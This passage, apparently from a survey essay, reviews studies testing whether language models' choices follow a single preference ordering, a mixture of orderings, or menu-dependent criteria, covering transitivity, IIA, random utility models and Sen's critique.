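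Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim more strictly. For each of 100 outcomes from the same list, they used a ladder of seven statements, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. They had the models compare every statement on the ladder with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, so the curve showing how often it chooses the ladder statement should never fall as the statements become more desirable. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these curves never fell. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Confusion about the order of the statements cannot explain much of the failure, because the models picked the better of two statements on the same ladder 97.3% of the time.

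They also found no steady improvement with scale. These are the shares of curves that never fell for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A defender of the single ordering can fairly reply that the test is strict, since one small dip in six steps fails the whole curve, and most curves were close to a rising one. Ajayi and colleagues answer that failures were concentrated in some subjects, such as religion and personal freedom, whereas noise would spread them evenly. This answer is weak, because in all three models of noisy choice, noise causes more reversals where scores are close, and the language models' scores may be closer together on the religion ladders. The temperature is a bigger problem for the defender. Ajayi and colleagues set it to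 zero, which leaves little sampling noise, so most of the dips probably come from scores that shift with the wording.

Ford and colleagues tested whether a single set of dollar values fits a model's answers, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for that person's preferences. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. The other offered two items at stated prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $250, the person gains $100 from X and $50 from Y, so Y would have to be $50 cheaper for the person to be indifferent.

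The models' answers often did not fit this arithmetic. The researchers repeated each question 15 times and compared averages, so random variation between replies cannot explain the gaps. Five of the six models failed in all nine of their question groups, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Yet the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Each model's answers were mostly consistent about which offer was better, but inconsistent about how much better it was.

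### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster found the same split when they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each option had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the scores of the letters directly for the seven models with public weights and relied mainly on repeated answers for the five commercial ones. They showed the options in both positions and removed the average effect of position from most of the tests.

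All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk. To test transitivity, the researchers took chains in which a model favoured a over b and b over c, then checked whether it also favoured a over c. The share of chains that passed ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o. Choosing at random between a and c would give 0.5.

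A simple formula that values a portfolio at μ − βR also explained most of the choices. Here μ is the expected return, R is the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. For the seven open models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the gaps between scores. This is stronger evidence for the view than a good fit with a separate score for every option, because the formula fits hundreds of menus with only two numbers, β and a scale factor. Every model was averse to risk, but β was nearly four times as large for the most averse model as for the least.

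The models did much worse on IIA. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others and measured how far the odds between the original two moved. If D is the change in the logarithm of the odds, their index is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

The index equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Taken at face value, an index of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means they changed by about 17%.

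Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not, and that the instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. How close to indifference it must be depends on the model. If Gemma 4 favours one portfolio by 20 to 1, a fifteenfold shift against that portfolio leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1, so the model still prefers it. If the odds start at 5 to 1, the same shift reverses the preference, although few people would call a model nearly indifferent when it chooses one option 83% of the time.

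The index also makes models with weak preferences look better than they should. With R held fixed, one extra percentage point of expected return multiplies Gemma 4's odds by about 4.4 but Llama 3.1 8B's by only 1.04. Llama has the best index of the twelve models, but by a rough conversion, the inferior portfolio shifts its choices as much as 4 points of return would, compared with 1.8 points for Gemma.

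When the two portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter, which fits the theory of Mazeika and colleagues that a model expresses indifference by sticking to one letter. But some of the models with the strongest letter bias also had the largest IIA violations, and Gemma 4 was worst on both measures. Whatever makes a model favour one position may therefore also affect its choices between options that differ.

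### The costs behind a diagnosis

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer how heavily models weigh different medical errors. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one prompt, the model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. In another, it diagnosed illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

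Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If p is the probability of illness, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing illness and 4p for ruling it out. A decision-maker who minimises expected loss will rule out illness when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses that best fitted the probabilities and decisions, using a softmax rule to allow for noise.

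The fitted costs reproduced between 61.3% and 82.2% of each model's ordinary decisions, while the costs elicited by asking the models directly reproduced only 24.2% to 60.4%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because they were derived from the decisions they had to match. The gap also varied widely, and for Llama-4 Scout it almost vanished when the costs were elicited for a specific patient. Some models deferred so often that a deferral cost close to zero would explain most of their decisions.

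Fitted costs can help predict what a change of prompt will do. When the researchers told models which costs to apply, the improvement predicted from the fitted costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs implied by the new decisions, though this comparison is partly circular.

The result hardest to reconcile with a single stable set of costs came from adding the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. The fit rose to between 85% and 100%, but the fitted costs changed, and models acted as if deferring had a higher cost than before. A different set of costs fits the decisions well under each prompt. A chooser with fixed costs would have no reason to act differently when told its own estimate.

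### Money pumps and their critics

Even if models do not yet have a single ordering, a developer might want to give them one. The usual argument for doing so is the money pump, which kept the person with circular preferences over the umbrella, raincoat and jacket paying for swaps. Gustafsson (2022) defends this argument at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*, using an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent trades A for C, then C for B, and finally pays to get A back.

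One objection is that an agent could avoid this by thinking ahead. An agent holding C can foresee that if it accepts B, it will then pay for A. It prefers keeping C to having A with less money, so it refuses B and loses nothing. Gustafsson replies that other series of trades exploit even agents who use foresight. He also rejects the objection that a resolute agent could make a plan and stick to it.

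The standard theorem on expected utility shows that anyone who satisfies certain axioms, such as completeness and transitivity, acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that exploitation is not part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show why anyone should satisfy the axioms, and money pumps are an attempt to provide a reason.

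An agent with one ordering plus noise can still lose money. Suppose a model values two options almost equally and chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1. If a trader repeatedly offers to swap one for the other for a penny, the model will accept about half the time and lose about half a penny per offer on average, even though its underlying scores are transitive. To avoid the loss, it would need less noise as well as a consistent ordering.

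Some evidence suggests that models are exploitable in practice. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that traders could exploit language models' intransitive preferences with money pumps, and their incoherent probabilities with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. For example, if a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain, it will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.20 to receive £1.

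Reasoning seems to make models' choices more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models against the four standard axioms of expected utility, which are completeness and transitivity applied to gambles, plus two further conditions. Andrews reports that the paper found widespread violations, but far fewer in models that reasoned at greater length.

### Testing consistency without an answer key

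Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train models. A representation theorem states that some objective, such as a utility function, rationalises a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy certain axioms. The "only if" half lets an evaluator reject a model whose choices break an axiom. The "if" half is more useful, because once the choices satisfy the axioms, no further test of the same data can show that no such objective rationalises them. The evaluator can generate thousands of artificial choices and check the model's answers against one another, without a human judging which answers are right.

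One of his tests concerns shopping with a budget, where the menu is every combination of goods the shopper can afford. The condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Suppose a model has £10 to spend on tea and coffee each week:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | £8 |
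| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | £8 |

In each week the model could have bought the other week's basket and had £2 left. Its first choice suggests that it prefers the first basket, but its second suggests the opposite. GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that arise over longer chains of purchases. By Afriat's theorem, if the model spends its whole budget every time and its choices satisfy GARP, then they are rationalised by some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

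A common measure of inconsistency in choices is the largest fraction of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because once the budgets shrink to £8, neither basket looks strictly better than the other. Andrews suggests training the model to choose more consistently by using one minus this fraction as a penalty. The measure can miss a violation when two baskets cost the same, but he proves that choosing the prices at random avoids this. He reports that Chen and colleagues obtained averages above 0.997 from GPT-3.5 in 2023, higher than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. Those tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and he expects richer tests to be harder to pass.

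Someone who believes a model has one ordering plus noise can see the penalty as a way to reduce the noise, while someone who doubts that current models have a single ordering can see it as a way to create one. In both cases the training doesn't determine which ordering the model ends up with, which Andrews concedes is a serious limit. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so he recommends the penalties only alongside other tests and training signals.

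Buchanan and Foster's last experiment shows how little we can learn about a model's preferences from their consistency alone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one almost indifferent to it and one much more cautious, and in both cases the model's choices closely matched the target. A model with either attitude could pass a consistency test perfectly, but a retired couple living on their savings would have good reason to care which attitude their adviser had.

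## The view that a model mixes several orderings

Inconsistent choices can come from noise around one ordering, but they can also come from a chooser that has several orderings and uses different ones at different times. Someone leaving the house may rank the umbrella first when thinking about staying dry and the jacket first when thinking about looking smart. An evaluator who recorded only the choices would see contradictions, although the person had a clear ranking on each occasion.

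Chawla and colleagues think language models are probably choosers of this kind. Models learn from text by millions of authors whose values conflict, and developers then adjust them using feedback from many people who may judge the same answer differently. On this view, a model resembles a parliament, with each answer coming from one member. Chawla and colleagues mean only that models behave as if this were so, and make no claim about their internal mechanisms.

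### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Suppose a model has three orderings of the jokes A, B and C. Each time it answers a question, it picks one of the three with equal probability.

| Ordering, funniest first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority answer** | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

The model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The majority answers form a cycle even though each individual answer came from an ordering. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century, and to the Marquis de Condorcet, who later formalised it as a paradox of voting. Neither the Bradley-Terry model nor Thurstone's can produce such a cycle.

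How easily a trader could exploit this model depends on how long the model keeps an ordering. If it draws a new one for every offer, a trader can keep offering the next joke round the cycle for a penny. The model will accept two-thirds of the time and lose two-thirds of a penny per offer on average, more than if it decided by tossing a coin. If it draws one ordering at the start of a conversation and keeps it, it will accept at most two swaps before it holds its favourite and stops trading. Repeated questions in separate conversations cannot distinguish the two cases.

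### What choice probabilities can rule out

A mixture of orderings can explain many patterns of choice, but not all of them. Economists and psychologists have derived several conditions that choice probabilities must satisfy if a given theory is true. In this table, "x beats y" means that the chooser picks x from the pair, and a strict ordering is one without ties.

| Condition | What it requires | What a violation rules out |
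|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time | The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Under the same conditions, x beats z at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities | Fixed scores with the same independent noise for every option |
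| Triangle inequality | The probabilities that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x add up to between 1 and 2 | Every mixture of strict orderings |
| Regularity | Adding an option never raises the probability of one already on the menu | Every mixture of strict orderings |
| Block-Marschak inequalities | Certain sums and differences of probabilities across menus are never negative | Every mixture of strict orderings |

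Strong stochastic transitivity follows from the way gaps between scores add up. If the umbrella scores above the raincoat and the raincoat scores above the jacket, the gap between the umbrella and the jacket is the largest of the three. When noise is equal for every pair, a larger gap means the higher-scoring option wins more often. So if the umbrella beats the raincoat 70% of the time and the raincoat beats the jacket 80% of the time, the umbrella must beat the jacket at least 80% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity, which is between the weak and strong conditions, requires only that the umbrella beat the jacket at least as often as the smaller of the two probabilities, here 70%. Biologists apply the same conditions to animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses them to grade how consistently roundworms choose between smells.

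The strong condition can fail even when there is only one ordering, if some options are noisier than others. For example, if x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 in Thurstone's model, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5, then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time. The means put the options in a clear order, but the chooser is very unsure what z is worth.

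The triangle inequality holds because any single ordering must agree with either one or two of the statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x". The average number of agreements over any mixture of orderings, which equals the sum of the three choice probabilities, must therefore lie between 1 and 2. The three jokes reach the upper limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, so no mixture can produce a stronger cycle.

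A chooser can break the triangle inequality without any cycle of majority choices. If x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time and x beats z 60% of the time, the rates for x over y, y over z and z over x sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2. No mixture of orderings fits these rates. At most 10% of the orderings could put y above x and at most 10% could put z above y, so at least 80% would put x above z, which is more than the observed 60%. For up to five options, a mixture fits the choices from pairs exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. With more options, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, as Caliari and Petri (2025) note in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*.

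Regularity requires that adding options to a menu never raise the probability of choosing an option x already on it. A mixture of orderings meets this requirement because each ordering satisfies condition alpha. If an ordering puts x first on a large menu, it also puts x first on any smaller menu drawn from the large one that still includes x. The share of orderings that put x first therefore cannot rise as the menu grows. Caliari and Petri report that economists often treat regularity as the version of alpha for choice probabilities.

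*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example in which two noisy choosers violate regularity. Averaged over the two, the probability of choosing x rises from 45% to 55% when z is added to a menu of x and y. No mixture of choosers who each follow an ordering could produce this rise, because averaging cannot create a violation of regularity if none of the choosers violates it alone. In this example both do, with the probability of choosing x rising from 20% to 30% for one and from 70% to 80% for the other.

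A mixture of orderings does not have to satisfy IIA, the condition on relative odds. When offered only jokes A and B, the model with three orderings favours A by 2 to 1, but when offered all three jokes it picks each equally often. The IIA failures that Buchanan and Foster found in language models are harder to explain this way, because the portfolio they added was worse than both of the others. If every ordering puts the added portfolio last, adding it cannot change which of the other two comes first, so a mixture of such orderings predicts no shift in the odds. A defender of mixtures would have to attribute the shift to something else, such as the changed layout of the prompt.

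Regularity guarantees that some mixture of orderings fits when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose a model chooses the umbrella over the raincoat half the time. It still chooses the umbrella half the time if the jacket is added, or if a poncho is added instead, but only 30% of the time if both are added. The umbrella's probability never rises as the menu grows, so these probabilities are consistent with regularity, but no mixture fits them. If adding the jacket doesn't lower the umbrella's probability, then the jacket must rank below the umbrella in every ordering in the mixture that ranks the umbrella above the raincoat. The same is true of the poncho, so the model should still choose the umbrella half the time when both are added.

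The Block-Marschak inequalities catch every failure of this kind. For each menu D and each option x in D, take all the menus E that contain everything in D. Add up P(x from E) over these menus, with a plus sign if E has an even number of extra options and a minus sign if it has an odd number:

Σ (−1)^(|E| − |D|) · P(x from E) ≥ 0.

If a mixture produced the choices, this sum is the share of orderings that put x above the rest of D and below everything outside D, so it cannot be negative. For joke A and the menu that contains only A, the sum is 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/3, which is the share of the ordering B, C, A, the only one that puts A last. In the poncho example, the sum for the umbrella and the menu of umbrella and raincoat is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2.

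Henry Block and Jacob Marschak showed around 1960 that every mixture satisfies these inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, that if the inequalities hold on every possible menu, some mixture of strict orderings reproduces the data exactly.

### Seven models and four kinds of question

Chawla and colleagues first tested the rival view, that one noisy ordering explains the choices, on seven models with public weights. Two of their four tasks, the jokes and the dilemmas about a runaway car, call for judgement. In the other two, which have correct answers, the models choose the US city with more people or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

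Their test measures how badly the choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by average win rate and took every triple in that order. For each triple, they calculated how far the probability that the first item beats the third falls short of the larger of two other probabilities, that the first beats the second and that the second beats the third. Sampling error alone creates some violations, so the average shortfall cannot be zero in real data. To estimate how large a shortfall to expect from sampling error, they fitted a curve that predicts the probability that one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. They required only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

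The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Different wordings of the question cannot explain the result, because the real shortfall was still larger when the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order of presentation.

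On the dilemmas, the excess ranged from about 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9 for OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model fits, but they use the term only for models with fixed scores and independent, identically distributed noise. Most economists use it for any fixed probability distribution over orderings. A mixture of orderings is a random utility model in this broader sense, so the test by Chawla and colleagues rejects one kind of random utility model in favour of another.

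The narrow definition also leaves out a version of the single-ordering view. Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome its own variance when they fitted Thurstone's model, and unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the example with the very noisy option. Much of the excess could therefore come from items on which a model's choices are noisy. The cycle of athlete, executive and old woman is better evidence against a single ordering, because Thurstone's model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices with any set of variances.

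### Counting the orderings

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five components to each model's choices on each task. A component has a score θ for every item and follows the Bradley-Terry model, except that it tosses a coin with probability α. The coin toss allows for models that state they are choosing at random. If component k has a weight of π(k), then

P(i over j) = Σₖ π(k) · [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(θₖ(j) − θₖ(i))) ].

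To summarise how many components matter, they calculated an effective number from the weights, exp(−Σ π log π). Two equal components count as 2, while a pair with weights of 90% and 10% counts as about 1.4. These were the results, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable answer:

| Model | Dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
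| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

One component is enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the dilemmas. The model tends to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture to the choices of human volunteers and found an effective number of 2.57 components. The largest human component, with a weight of 59%, resembles Gemma 4's ordering. Another, with a weight of 26%, is roughly the opposite and favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Averaging the human choices into one ranking would hide this disagreement. If a language model contained a similar split, a user who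 asked once might get an answer from the minority component and have no way of knowing.

But Gemma 4's result is a problem for the theory. The shortfall in its choices on the dilemmas was about 3 percentage points larger than expected, so the first test rejected a single noisy ordering. Yet the mixture model needed only one component, and a single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the mixture does not explain why Gemma 4 failed the test.

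The tasks with correct answers raise a different doubt, because a model can need several components there without holding several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needs about three components for city populations. Two of them, with weights of 29% and 12%, rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the component with the largest weight ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, and contrast it with the plural values they see in the dilemmas. Fitting the mixture model does not distinguish the two, since it yields several components in both cases. An evaluator has to examine what each component ranks highly, which was difficult even for the dilemmas, where neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main components has a clear moral interpretation.

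### Does the mixture predict better?

Adding components to a model never worsens its fit to the same data, so the researchers also tested the mixture on choices they had not used to fit it. They randomly divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four groups and predicted the choices in the fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single-component model. It improved predictions most for the dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and populations.

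Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on jokes and populations to models having close to one component there, but their own counts do not support this. Five of the seven models have an effective number of components above 1.6 on jokes, and four have one above 2 on populations. In many of these cases, the extra components barely improved the predictions. Chawla and colleagues also did not test a single-ordering model with a separate variance for each item, which might have matched the mixture with far fewer parameters.

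The estimated number of orderings in the mixture depends heavily on the assumed form of the statistical model, because choices from pairs do not determine the orderings behind them. Suppose a language model picks each of three jokes over each of the others exactly half the time. It might have two opposite orderings in equal shares, use all six possible orderings equally, or choose at random from each pair, and the choice rates would be the same in every case. Asking for a ranking of all three jokes in one reply would help distinguish these cases, since a model with two opposite orderings should return only those two.

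The researchers checked their method on artificial data with a known number of components. It recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five. This shows that the method can find components where they exist, but not that real models have them. The counts of 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the maximum of five, where the method is least reliable. Although the first test treated each wording and order separately, the mixtures combined all eight versions of the question. Some components may therefore reflect how a model answers when given the role of a professional comedian, for example, rather than no role.

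Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across items, and that nobody has independently confirmed the components. They suggest looking for matching themes in models' written reasoning or matching patterns in their internal activity.

### The triangle inequality and two studies of gambles

The triangle inequality tests the mixture view directly, because no mixture of orderings, however many it contains, can violate it. Researchers have used it to study people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. For instance, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose repeatedly between pairs drawn from five items.

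*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* applied the same test to Llama models in 2025. It used five sets of five gambles, taken from experiments on human intransitivity. In one set, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. People may choose the larger prize when they compare neighboring gambles, because the odds differ so little, but choose the better odds when they compare the first and last gambles, which creates a cycle.

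The language models answered each question with a single token. The researchers wrote the gambles in six formats and collected 20 answers for every pair in each format. They compared two hypotheses, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings, with an unrestricted model that allowed any probabilities. They counted a hypothesis as failing when the unrestricted model explained the answers more than about three times as well. The mixture failed in 10 of 300 tests and weak stochastic transitivity in 1 of 300. Seven of the 11 failures came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For nine of the ten language models, the mixture was generally the best of the three explanations.

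This is weaker support for mixtures than it appears. Twenty answers per pair can reveal only large violations. The researchers also combined the answers from both orders of presentation, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pass both tests without comparing the gambles. This might be why the base models, which have had no training in following instructions, never failed.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in a larger follow-up, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. Many of the 20 open models they tested violated transitivity substantially and systematically. They read the probability of each answer directly from the models instead of estimating it from a few replies. They varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2 and gave some models a record of their ten previous choices. They also added stricter versions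 of weak stochastic transitivity, in which a model that picks x over y and y over z at least 75% (or 90%) of the time must pick x over z at least that often.

Whether a model satisfies the triangle inequality can depend on the temperature. In the earlier example, the model's scores form a cycle, and at a temperature of 1 it picks the favoured option in each pair 73% of the time. The three probabilities add up to 2.19, so no mixture fits. At a temperature of 2, each probability falls to 62% and the sum to 1.87, so a mixture does fit, although the scores are the same. Passing the test at one temperature is therefore poor evidence that a model contains several orderings.

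### Eighteen watches and 8,807 menus

All these results come from pairwise choices. The strongest test of the mixture view uses larger menus, since regularity and the Block-Marschak inequalities place no restrictions on pairwise choices alone. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, ran such a test on two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They use "random utility" in the broad sense, so their test covers any mixture of strict orderings.

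The options were 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. The prompt told the model that it was spending its own money and had to pick exactly one watch, with no ties or refusals. Chang and colleagues used every pair, every triple and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus. They showed each menu to each model 2,000 times and shuffled the watches every time, so each model made more than 17 million choices.

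Eighteen watches have about 6.4 quadrillion strict orderings, so nobody could try every mixture. There are only about 2.4 million Block-Marschak inequalities, but checking them requires choice probabilities from all 262,143 possible menus. Chang and colleagues treat the missing probabilities as unknowns. Their program searches for the complete set of probabilities that satisfies every inequality and comes closest to the observed choices. If even the closest set is further from the data than sampling error can explain, no mixture fits. Earlier methods had not finished after 24 hours, while the new one took about two minutes per model, including the statistical tests.

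Neither model's choices fit a mixture of orderings. The distance from the nearest mixture was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.94 to 14.84) and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.45 to 8.99).

With so many answers, even a tiny departure would be statistically significant, so its size matters more than the rejection. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the probabilities on all the menus. Dividing it by the square root of 8,807 gives a typical distance per menu of 0.143 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.077 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Suppose that on every menu the model picks one watch too often and another too rarely by the same amount, d. The distance per menu is then √(d² + d²), or about 1.41d, so d is about 10 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and 5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Even at the lower ends of the confidence intervals, d would be about 9 and 4 points.

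About one in ten of GPT-6 Luna's choices on a typical menu would have to change to fit a mixture of orderings, and more if the errors are spread over many watches. That is too many to ignore, though a mixture still describes most of the choices. The figures are averages that give extra weight to large errors, so the models may fit a mixture closely on many menus and badly on a few.

Chang and colleagues also tested a small set of choices from an earlier experiment on choice overload, with 25 options and 301 menus. The distance per menu is 0.13, close to GPT-6 Luna's, but the test did not reject a mixture because sampling error could account for a gap of that size. Without thousands of answers per menu, the test could easily have failed to reject a mixture for a language model too.

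The result counts against single orderings as well as mixtures of them. Fixed scores with random noise, as in the models of Thurstone and Luce, produce a probability distribution over orderings, so the test rejects them too. Allowing ties would not help if the model breaks them at random in the same way on every menu, because this is also a mixture. A simple bias towards one position cannot explain the failure either. A model that always bought the first watch on the list would pass the test, because shuffling makes every watch equally likely to come first, as in a mixture that uses all the orderings equally.

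A bias that grows with the length of the list can violate regularity even if the model has one stable ordering. Suppose a model follows its ordering when it compares two watches but picks at random half the time when it sees ten. A watch that it never buys from a pair would then win 5% of the time on a menu of ten. Violations could also arise because the watches on offer change how the model compares them. Chang and colleagues report a single distance for all the menus together, which fits either explanation. Testing menus of one size at a time would help to separate them, because a model whose rate of random choice depends only on the length of the list should fit a mixture on the 816 triples alone.

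## The view that choice may properly depend on the menu

GPT-6 Luna's choices among watches fit no mixture of orderings, perhaps because the watches on offer changed how the model compared them. In his 1993 paper on the internal consistency of choice, Sen argued that such a change need not be an error, though anyone who thinks a sound chooser follows an ordering has to count it as one. In his view, a pattern of choices is consistent or inconsistent only once somebody specifies something outside it, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

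Suppose someone takes x from a menu of x and y, but takes y when z is also there. This breaks condition alpha, since y is chosen from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, restates Sen's reason for denying that the two choices contradict each other. The statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are contradictory whatever the speaker is trying to do, but choices are acts, and acts do not conflict in this way. To find a conflict, an observer has to assume that taking x from the pair shows that the chooser thinks x is better than y, and that z has no bearing on that judgement, and either assumption could be false.

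The argument also applies to choices that pass the test. A dinner guest who cares about good manners above all might take an apple whether the bowl holds two or only one. An ordering that ranks taking an apple above taking nothing rationalises his choices, but taking the last apple conflicts with his aim.

### Manners and information

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's example of a person at a dinner table who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the one she left behind. Her choices violate alpha, but she always follows the rule of never taking the last apple. Another of Sen's guests always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She picks the small slice when the only other slice is medium, and the medium slice when there is also a large one.

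Fairness can have the same effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell a story by Luce and Raiffa about an arbitrator, which I illustrate here with numbers. Suppose she has to divide £10 between Ann and Bob, and gives them £5 each. She then learns that Bob may not receive more than £5. The even split is still possible, but it would now give Bob his maximum and leave Ann £5 short of hers. If the arbitrator thinks that both should give something up, she may switch to £6 for Ann and £4 for Bob. She would then have rejected the even split from a smaller menu after choosing it from a larger one.

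In other examples, the chooser learns something from the menu. A person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu. The restaurant customer who switched from fish to steak after hearing about the snails and frogs' legs also learned from the menu.

Bossert and Suzumura show that a single ordering can explain both choices in the tea example if it ranks outcomes instead of menu items. Suppose the person's ranking, from best to worst, is tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine. When the acquaintance offers only tea, the person doesn't know which kind of house it is and takes the chance. When the acquaintance also offers cocaine, the person learns that the house has cocaine and stays at home.

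Bhattacharyya and colleagues call such cases menu-dependent information and separate them from those of the last apple and the arbitrator, which they call menu-dependent criteria. The restaurant customer could explain, without mentioning the menu, that he wants a well-cooked meal, whereas the guest has to mention what else is in the basket to explain why she leaves the apple. If a friend assured the customer that the kitchen was good, he would have no reason to switch, but no fact about the apple's taste would make the guest take the last one.

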